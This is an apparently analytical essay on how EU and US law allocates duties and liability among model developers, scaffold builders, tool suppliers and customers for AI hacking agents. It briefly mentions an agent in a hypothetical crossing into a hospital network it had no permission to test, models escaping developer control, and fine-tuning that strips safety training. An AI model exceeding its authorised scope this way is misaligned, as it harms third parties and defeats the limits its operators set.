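*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this approach was convenient when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Regulators could track the resources needed, roughly predict what a training run would produce, and keep the burden on the large companies best able to bear it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a strong version in which only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky systems, and access to the latest chips might depend on taking part.

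*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. These companies can add capabilities or weaken safety features, which may make rules on the original developer ineffective. But they are so numerous and varied that regulating them all directly might be impractical and stifle innovation. The paper therefore predicts that regulators will need to make the original developers reduce these risks, for example by restricting how customers can modify their models.

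This works best when the developer hosts the model. In the example of companies A, B, C and D, A can monitor B's agent, cut it off, and refuse to let B fine-tune the model. A loses those powers if it publishes the weights. An article on California's earlier bill, *SB 1047*, notes that legislators had to limit a proposed shutdown requirement to computers the developer controls, because a developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

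In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object that control at the source relies on a single barrier. Nuclear non-proliferation has been enormously costly, but governments could enforce it to some extent because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. A cheaper training method could then make these restrictions ineffective.

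They would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. That work would include AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, payments to people who report flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses, and some also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

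Other critics argue that restricting models is itself harmful. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, warns in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and distract from strengthening computer systems. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, argues that skilled attackers had combined several models into capable systems before Mythos existed, so government controls on access mainly slow defenders.

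Supporters of control at the source can reply that the law can still reach open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that attackers would have to download a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service, and that US law covers the main companies that provide both. The article accepts that the law cannot easily reach companies and facilities abroad. This gap is large because the developers of well-known open-weight models include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

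Regulators could control models at the source without banning open weights. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has stressed that the company never advocated such a ban and has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A rule based on this distinction would depend on a capability test, and the evaluator would have to test models with the scaffolds and tools that people could add after release.

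The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders do with it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, which was also Anthropic's reason for giving software makers early access to Mythos. They also point out that conventional tools have long been able to find flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders benefited because they had the same tools. This comparison is less convincing because Mythos's clearest advantage is in building exploits, and experience with tools that find flaws is a poor guide to that.

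### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies, whatever models they make. They argue that many of a developer's risks do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run dozens of small models together as one powerful system. The list of companies at the frontier also changes much more slowly than the models do. They conclude that duties should depend on a characteristic of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

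Some supporters of regulating companies compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can assess medicines one at a time, because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI products are more like financial products, because developers can keep changing the model, the scaffold and the safeguards after release.

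Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. If a law requires a report for each new model, someone has to decide whether that includes a fine-tuned version or an old model in a new scaffold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its models or systems. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially. A developer that made its agent far better at hacking only by rewriting the scaffold would have to report the improvement.

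A spending threshold would also cover a large company that trained its models with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic did with most of the models it released in 2026. And it would give developers less reason to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities. If a law applied only to models known to have such capabilities, a developer could escape its duties by not running the tests.

A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that such attempts would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

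A more serious weakness is that the law would probably miss small system providers. In the four-party example, it would cover A if A spent enough, but probably not B or C. The sample wording counts only spending on developing or training models, so B might not be covered even if it spent $1 billion on scaffolds. This fits poorly with Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of model-based rules, which they fault partly for leaving out scaffolds. Their wording is only illustrative, but a broader definition of spending would not solve the problem, because a scaffold as effective as Singer and colleagues' Incalmo could cost far less than $1 billion to build.

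*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a possible fix by counting companies as frontier developers if they train models from scratch or significantly extend what an existing model can do, including by adding tool use. That could cover B, but the regulator would again need tests of systems to determine whether B's extension was significant.

Open-weight models are also a problem for rules on developers. The law can impose duties on a developer before it publishes its weights, but it cannot supervise everyone who downloads them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on large developers may not be adequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer". They argue that the newest dangers would still come from the leading companies, and that governments should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.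 Rules on models have the same difficulty after release, so it is not a reason to prefer them to rules on developers.

A law can also cover companies based on the models they have trained, and then impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a version that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing a threshold. It also recommends being ready to replace the measure itself, such as compute or number of users, as technology changes.

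### Combining several kinds of regulation

Goemans and colleagues would keep rules on models and add four other layers, because extra running time, better scaffolds and access to restricted resources can add capability that a developer's tests missed.

| Layer | Possible measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| System | Providers test and safeguard products that are much more capable than their base model | Finding those providers among a large number of ordinary ones |
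| Company | Internal review of new scaffolds and longer reasoning; perhaps registration or authorisation | Open-weight models, box-ticking and an advantage for established companies |
| Agent | Limits on access, an identifier for each agent, rules for communication between agents | Evaluators need better tests of how agents interact |
| Cloud | Identity checks on customers; automated monitoring for misuse or unusual computing use | Privacy law, confidential workloads and coordination between providers |

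Suppose A hosts its model, tests it in a standard scaffold and tells B what the tests covered. B finds that its agent does far better than the model alone, so B runs its own tests and limits which networks the agent can enter. An identifier lets a victim trace an attack by the agent back to D. If D's computing use suddenly jumps and an automated filter flags the content as dangerous, the cloud company may inspect selected records, unless the activity fits the normal work of a verified customer. Goemans and colleagues add resilience for attacks that get past all these layers.

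The companies would depend on one another for information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that model providers generally have more technical expertise, while system providers and the organisations that use their products know more about the context. It also warns that software companies have sometimes shifted responsibility to users who had little practical control. Adding layers could make this worse if each company assumed that another was responsible. A law would therefore have to give each duty to a company that can carry it out.

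Under rules for the system layer, B might prefer not to find out how capable its agent is, because it would have extra duties only if the agent were much more capable than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about the same incentive for model developers. A regulator could avoid this problem by commissioning an independent tester to compare the agent with the model, at least for products designed for sensitive work such as cybersecurity.

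Goemans and colleagues accept that not all their proposals are ready to implement, and that critics may expect fragmented regulation. They answer that governments would be unprepared if they waited until rules on models failed. This is a good reason to develop the other layers now, but not to make every layer compulsory at once.

A further objection is that the extra layers matter little if the base model sets the limit on what a scaffold can achieve. The *ExploitBench* results mostly support this for the hardest attacks, so restricting access to Mythos would do more to prevent those attacks than any rule on scaffolds.

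The Incalmo results support Goemans and colleagues on easier attacks. With the Incalmo scaffold, a small, older model succeeded in most of the simulated networks, and rules that applied only to the most capable models would not have covered it.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on the kind of harm. If the main worry is a rare catastrophe that only the best models make possible, regulators should concentrate on testing those models and securing their weights. The other layers matter more if the main worry is the total damage from high-volume crimes such as phishing, which make up most of the extra harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate.

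The choice of whom to regulate also depends on who can still act once a system proves dangerous. If one company hosts the model, regulating that company is useful even when most of the added capability comes from someone else's scaffold. If the weights are public, regulators would have to rely on the scaffold's developer, the cloud companies and the defenders of the networks under attack.

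## Which companies EU and US rules reach

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, while the main American laws and proposals apply to models and the companies that train them. Suppose company A trained its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns more than $500 million a year and sells access to the model in Europe and the United States. Company B builds its security agent on that model without changing the weights. Company C's scanner is a conventional program that checks a network against a list of known weaknesses. Customer D is a business that runs B's agent.

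### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The European Commission explains that a model is an essential component of a system but not a system by itself. It becomes one when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

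The EU AI Act has duties for only one class of model, the general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not count, even at 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, the model rules would probably not cover a program that only designs proteins, even if it gave an agent a dangerous capability.

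Company A's model is general-purpose, so A must document it for regulators, tell companies such as B what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The model was also trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes it poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, A must therefore also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing the weights under an open-source licence would not exempt A from these duties, because the exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

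Company B provides a system, and EU law calls it a "downstream provider". According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, this term covers anyone who builds a model into a system, whether the model is their own or someone else's. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated as two separate objects. Company A has duties for the model, Company B has duties for the agent, and Company D may have others as the "deployer", the organisation that uses the agent.

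B's duties depend mostly on the agent's purpose. The Act bans a few practices. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, education, border control and critical infrastructure, and it requires disclosure that some other systems are AI. The remaining systems have no requirements. When preparing the Act, the Commission estimated that these would make up 85% of systems.

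Nannini and colleagues point out that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. An agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that can break into company networks does not clearly fit any of the listed high-risk areas. The EU's rules for AI systems mainly regulate uses, and a dangerous capability alone does not trigger the strictest of them.

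B's marketing could make its system high-risk. Draft Commission guidance, described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. The high-risk requirements do not start until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

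For now, B must comply with the bans and the disclosure rules. Since August 2026, providers have had to design agents so that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent should also disclose whom it acts for. This could be a problem for a security agent that tests a company's defences by sending its staff fake emails.

C's scanner is probably not an AI system, because it checks a fixed list and infers very little. The Act could still reach C through B. If B's agent were high-risk, B and C would need a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that B needs from C to comply. This rule exempts publicly available tools under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models.

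### Tools as a reason to designate a model

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the Commission should consider. Point (e) includes test results, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Other points cover the number of users and whether the model handles special kinds of data, such as biological sequences.

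This is the legal basis for the Commission's statement, quoted earlier, that tool use can be decisive. Suppose A had instead trained the 70-billion-parameter model from the section on compute, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The model would be below the threshold, but if agents built on it performed as well as the most advanced models, the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk. A would have all the duties for systemic risk from the day the Commission informed it of the decision. B, whose scaffold had raised the agents' performance to that level, would have no new duties, because the Act puts them on the model's developer.

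It is less clear which tools count. A narrow reading covers only the tools A itself connects to the model, such as a search engine built into its service, while a wide reading also covers anything customers might connect. The words "has access to" fit the narrow reading better, since a file of weights has access to nothing until someone runs it. But according to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, or when deployers interact with it, which supports the wide reading. The wide reading would also be more useful, because a developer could otherwise avoid designation by leaving its customers to supply the tools.

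The European Commission expects the standard for designation, set by "the most advanced models", to rise over time, so a model does not qualify by reaching a fixed level of danger. A two-year-old model with a new scaffold might be as dangerous as last year's best model and still fall short of this year's, although the Commission could also consider its impact.

Safeguards do not exempt a model from classification either. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept filters or other mitigations as a reason. These count only towards the later duty to reduce the risk. A's model would be classified the same way even with excellent filters, so at this stage the law attributes the risk to the model rather than the product.

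*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for this purpose, or if its system lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification.

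A product can therefore be legal because it has a good filter, while another built on the same weights is banned for lacking one. The Omnibus also says that the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical capability. Lawmakers could write a similar test for hacking agents, based on what a user can get from the finished product without rebuilding it. The Act currently has no such ban on hacking agents.

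### When a company becomes the provider of someone else's model

A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

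A third of the training compute for A's model is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than most companies could afford. Even Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B used only about a thirty-sixth of the compute needed to meet the threshold for that model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

If B does not know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one twentieth of the figure above. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a customer that fine-tunes heavily could become a provider at a much lower level of compute.

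Adding a scaffold does not count on this measure. B has done no training, so its modification used no training compute, even if the scaffold raises the agent's success rate from 10% to 80%. The guidelines also treat modifying a model and integrating it into a system as different activities, since a company can do either without the other. B could become the model's provider on this ground only if the Commission set its indicator aside and found that the scaffold had changed the model's own capabilities. That finding would be hard to justify, because the weights are unchanged.

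The indicator also misses some changes to the weights that matter for safety. As described earlier, a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. A company could do this with far less than a third of the original compute, yet it might greatly increase the systemic risk, which is one of the changes the guidelines are meant to cover. The guidelines are not binding and the Commission promises to assess each case, so it could still treat such a company as a provider. But its General FAQ describes the one-third rule as the specific test, and a company planning its compliance would reasonably rely on that.

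If B fine-tunes the model through A's online service, A keeps control of the weights, which the guidelines suggest may be an important factor in deciding which of them made the modification. If B does cross the threshold, it has to document only its own changes. However, if the original model has systemic risk, a heavily modified version is presumed to have it too, so B would also have to notify the Commission and meet the safety duties.

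B can also become the model's provider without changing its weights. Suppose A clearly rules out the distribution or use of its model in the EU, but B builds the model into an agent and sells the agent there anyway. The Commission would then treat B as the provider of both the model and the agent. B would have to evaluate the model for systemic risk and secure it against theft, even if the weights had never left A's computers. In this case the rule depends on who brought the model to the EU market, regardless of where the capability comes from.

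### Supervision after the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's AI Office already had sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Since the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, it has also had sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. A developer therefore can't split the supervision of a model and its product by putting them in separate subsidiaries.

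The AI Office would therefore supervise both A's model and any agent that A builds on it. It can inspect premises, demand information, impose fines and withdraw a system from the market. National authorities would supervise B's agent, while the AI Office supervised the model inside it. National authorities would also supervise D, even if D used A's own agent, unless D belonged to A's group.

This arrangement works better when one company builds both the model and the agent than it does in the four-party example. If A's own agent broke into a network, the AI Office could examine the weights, scaffold and safeguards together. If B's agent did so, a national authority could investigate B but would need the AI Office's cooperation to learn whether the fault lay in A's model. If A bought B, oversight of the agent would move to the AI Office, even though the agent had not changed.

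As exceptions, national authorities keep responsibility for AI in regulated products, for certain systems used by police, border agencies and banks, and for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure and the courts. The infrastructure exception matters because attacks on power and water supplies are among the harms people fear most from AI hacking. If A sold a high-risk system for a power grid, a national authority would supervise the system, and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

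National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a system under its control, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### California's definitions

California's SB 53 uses the term "artificial intelligence model" for almost exactly what the EU calls an AI system. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines it as a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and can infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. B's agent would fit that definition, but the law doesn't cover it because the narrower definitions that determine who has duties depend on training.

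A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

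These definitions exclude B even if it fine-tunes A's model. The fine-tuned model would have taken more than 10^26 operations in total, but the definition of a developer refers to the computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use. On the most natural reading, B would need to use 10^26 operations of its own. That is half the compute used to train A's original model, whereas the EU threshold is a third.

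A is a large frontier developer, so it must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

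The law partly accounts for what customers build. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others to combine with other software, so A must publish its report before or when it first gives B access. But if A later gives the same model a far better scaffold, it is unclear whether that creates a "substantially modified version" that needs a new report. A must explain in its framework how it decides this, which leaves much of the decision to A.

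Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill. They acknowledged in the final law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Its first recommendations are due within weeks of Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold.

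### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

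The oversight condition makes the scaffold legally important. If B's agent brings down a hospital network by itself, A's model may meet the definition. If the scaffold stops before each step for D's approval, the model probably does not meet it, even if it found every weakness and wrote every exploit for the same attack. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 is hard to classify because AI did most of the work but people intervened at a few important decisions. The law has no such condition for weapons, so a model that only advises a person can qualify.

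If D's attack does meet the definition and causes $2 billion in damage, A must report it within 15 days of discovering it. B has no duty to report, even though B may be able to tell from its logs what happened long before A notices. B could still report the attack through the channel that the law creates for members of the public.

### Information available elsewhere

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, does not count the risk from information in a model's output if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. The committee's analysis lists this exclusion among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The exclusion resembles the baseline in an uplift study, because the developer is responsible only for what its model adds to public knowledge.

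The scope of the exclusion depends largely on what "form" means. Suppose 30 published papers together contain everything needed for a dangerous procedure, and A's model combines them into one plan and answers a beginner's questions about it. A could argue that every fact is already public, and a regulator could reply that no public source presents the facts in anything like that form. The regulator seems to have the better argument, since otherwise the exclusion would cover nearly all help with known methods, and the law's mention of "expert-level assistance" would serve little purpose. The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that much of AI's help to a novice is in finding the right source.

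For an agent with a search engine, the exclusion depends on how the agent uses what it finds. If the agent repeats a public web page, the information came from the tool and A can ignore it. If the agent uses the page to choose its next attack, the exclusion should not apply, because it covers information and the harm comes from an action. Code is harder to classify. An exploit copied from a public website is easily described as information available elsewhere, but a new exploit written by the model is not.

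Foundation models do not count as alternative sources, so A cannot defend its model by showing that an open-weight model gives the same answer. This prevents some of the "risk creep" described earlier. But the law does not specify whether a chatbot's answer counts as a public source once someone publishes it on an ordinary website. If it does, the exclusion will cover more information as more AI-written text appears online.

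### Harm caused together with other software

SB 53 also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This is the closest the law comes to addressing how to divide a capability between a model and its tools.

The exclusion probably changes little, because the main definition already applies only where the developer's work will materially contribute to the harm. A risk to which the model adds nothing would usually fall outside that definition. The exclusion makes clear that a model's presence in a system is not enough. For example, if C's scanner finds a weakness, a conventional program exploits it, and A's model only writes a summary afterwards, the model has not materially contributed to the harm.

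A contribution can be material without being the largest. In the invented example from the section on dividing results, the model's share ranged from 8 to 50 of the 78 points, depending on the order of the calculation. Even 8 points might be material if the attack would have failed without them. SB 53 contains no formula for dividing the credit and does not need one, because the test is only whether the model's part was significant.

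However, whether a model's contribution is material may depend on what it is compared with. In the Incalmo tests, a conventional attack program with no language model made little progress, so Claude Sonnet 4's contribution was clearly material compared with having no model. But the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 also usually succeeded with the same scaffold, so a frontier model's contribution to the same attack might look minor compared with that of a smaller model anyone could have used instead.

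The law does not state which comparison to use here. One clue is that a developer cannot point to other foundation models under the exclusion for public information. Applying the same principle to combined software would mean comparing the model with having no foundation model at all. That reading would be consistent and would stop developers from excusing their own models by pointing to those of others.

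Neither exclusion moves a duty from A to B or C. If A's model did not materially contribute to a harm, the risk falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the law does not require anyone to identify who supplied the capability instead.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act then awaiting the governor's signature. That version would have banned the release of frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

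It also had a narrower test of causation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm had to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities, the developer's actions had to be a substantial factor in it, and the harm could not have been "reasonably prevented".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban on release, replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

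The result for the four companies is the same as in California. A has duties because it trained a large model and has enough revenue. B, C and D have no duties, however much capability B's scaffold or C's scanner adds.

### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has restricted particular models without a new law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

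The controls clearly affected access. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so customers use them through its service, and withdrawing a model ends that use. A rule that only stopped Anthropic from sending the weights abroad would not have required a withdrawal. We cannot tell from the withdrawal whether the controls also covered transfers of the weights, but a government that objected to people using a model online would be unlikely to want its weights sent abroad.

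If A received such an order, B's agent would stop working the same day unless B could switch to another model. B would lose its product without having broken any rule, and D would lose its security agent. C could keep selling its scanner. Controlling access to a hosted model therefore affects every system built on it, safe or dangerous, but would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

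An executive order from the same month also focused on model developers. It called for a voluntary framework in which they give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Lawfare article argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice.

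### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so A would still have to comply with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

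| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What its main duties attach to |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Frontier models, through evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | The release of an advanced model, which would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Models and the companies that develop them, with government evaluators working inside the companies |

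The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards regulating the company. Evaluators inside company A could see new scaffolds and unreleased tools as well as finished models. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and separate provisions cover liability. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

An approval rule like the MONITOR Act's works best if the danger is present when the developer releases the model. If another company publishes a much better scaffold six months later, the developer has released nothing new, and approval of the original model would not cover the change unless the regulator could reopen its decision.

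### Who owes what

The table assumes the facts given at the start of this section. The federal column covers the June 2026 controls and the three proposals.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, model developer | Documentation, information for B, a copyright policy and a training-data summary; also notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security. The AI Office supervises. | A published safety framework and incident reports; in California, also a report on each new frontier model | Withdrawal of a model if the government orders it; evaluation or approval if a proposal passes |
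| B, system provider | Compliance with the bans and disclosure rules; full requirements from December 2027 at the earliest if the agent is high-risk. A national authority supervises. | Nothing, unless it trains a frontier model itself | No direct duty under the June controls, but B loses its product if A must withdraw the model |
| C, tool supplier | A written agreement with B if the agent is high-risk, unless the tool is free and open-source | Nothing | Nothing under the June controls |
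| D, customer | Compliance with the bans; a deployer's duties if the agent is high-risk. A national authority supervises. | Nothing | Nothing under the June controls, but D may lose access to the agent |

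## Liability when the model and the tools come from different companies

Companies B, C and D have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but they could still have to pay large damages after an attack, because liability law applies regardless of compute thresholds or who trained the model.

Suppose D runs B's agent to test the security of D's own network. That network shares a connection with a hospital's, and the agent crosses into the hospital's network and shuts down a server there. The shutdown delays a patient's treatment, and she suffers a lasting injury. The hospital spends $2 million on repairs.

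A court hearing the patient's claim would ask which company caused her injury and whether the law gives a reason to make it pay. It would not need to know where the agent's hacking ability came from. In a negligence claim, the reason is that the company was careless, and in a product liability claim, that it sold a defective product. A few activities, such as blasting with explosives, carry strict liability, so whoever does them pays for the resulting harm even without carelessness or a defect.

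An agent can have a dangerous capability without being defective. A security agent would be useless to D if it couldn't find a way into a network. The likely defect here is that the agent entered a network it had no permission to test. Even if the ability to break in came entirely from A's weights, the fault could lie with B for setting no limits on where the agent could go.

A court does not need a unique way to divide credit, which the worked example showed does not exist. If removing either the model or the scaffold would have prevented the injury, both are causes of it. The court can then turn to fault and defects.

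### The US component-parts rule

State courts make most American law on defective products. Many follow the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 5 of its Third Restatement on products liability, which The Florida Bar quotes, covers the liability of companies whose components go into someone else's product.

Under the component parts rule, the seller of a component is liable if the component is defective in itself and the defect causes the harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Otherwise, the company that made the finished product is responsible for it. California's version of the rule, in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, has the same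 two grounds for liability.

In a case that reached the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the claimants blamed deaths on a generator. Fuji had made only the engine. The trial court decided that Fuji owed the victims no duty under section 5, although the generator could not have run without an engine.

The component-parts defence does not protect the maker of a component that is itself unsafe. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability* describes a case against Autoliv, which had supplied Ford with allegedly defective parts for an airbag system. The California court rejected the defence because Autoliv had not disproved the claim that its design was defective. The usual reason for the defence, according to the same article, is that the maker of the finished product is better placed to judge whether a component suits it.

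Liability therefore depends largely on what counts as substantial participation. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 and referred to the Restatement's commentary for the limits of that term. According to that commentary, a seller participates substantially if it designs a component specifically for the finished product or plays a large part in choosing which component the product needs. Giving technical advice about the component is not enough by itself.

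Company A sells the same model to thousands of customers, so it resembles the sellers of off-the-shelf components who, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ, often avoid liability. Its position would change if its engineers helped design B's agent, or if it fine-tuned a version of the model to work with C's scanner. Publishing instructions for connecting tools would probably not change its position.

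Unlike an engine maker, which loses control of the engine when it sells it, A still runs the model for B and may be able to see what the agent is doing. Patients could argue that A was negligent in failing to stop an attack passing through its service. That claim concerns A's conduct, so the component-parts rule would not necessarily defeat it.

American courts have not settled whether software is a "product". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot application proceed. It also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, on the theory that Google had substantially participated in integrating its language model into the application. At that stage the court assumed the allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle before trial.

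### The EU directive on defective products

EU law is clearer about software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products.

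The directive treats software as a product, whether a company sells it separately or builds it into something else. The recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* names AI systems as an example. Software counts however a company supplies it, including as a hosted service, so B's agent is a product. A's model and C's scanner are most naturally components of that agent, since a component can be intangible.

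A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product and what other products they can be expected to connect to it. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim from the makers of both, but only if the component was integrated within the control of the product's manufacturer. This includes additions by others that the manufacturer authorised.

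A court can help claimants with proof by ordering a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The patient may need both kinds of help because she has no access to A's weights or B's logs.

The definition of a manufacturer, which DataGuidance quotes, includes a company that puts its own name on a product or develops one for its own use. If D had built its own agent from A's model, D would be the manufacturer, even if it never sold a copy.

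A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. If no product safety rule sets a standard for what is substantial, a modification qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. An update can qualify, and so can changes from an AI system's continuous learning.

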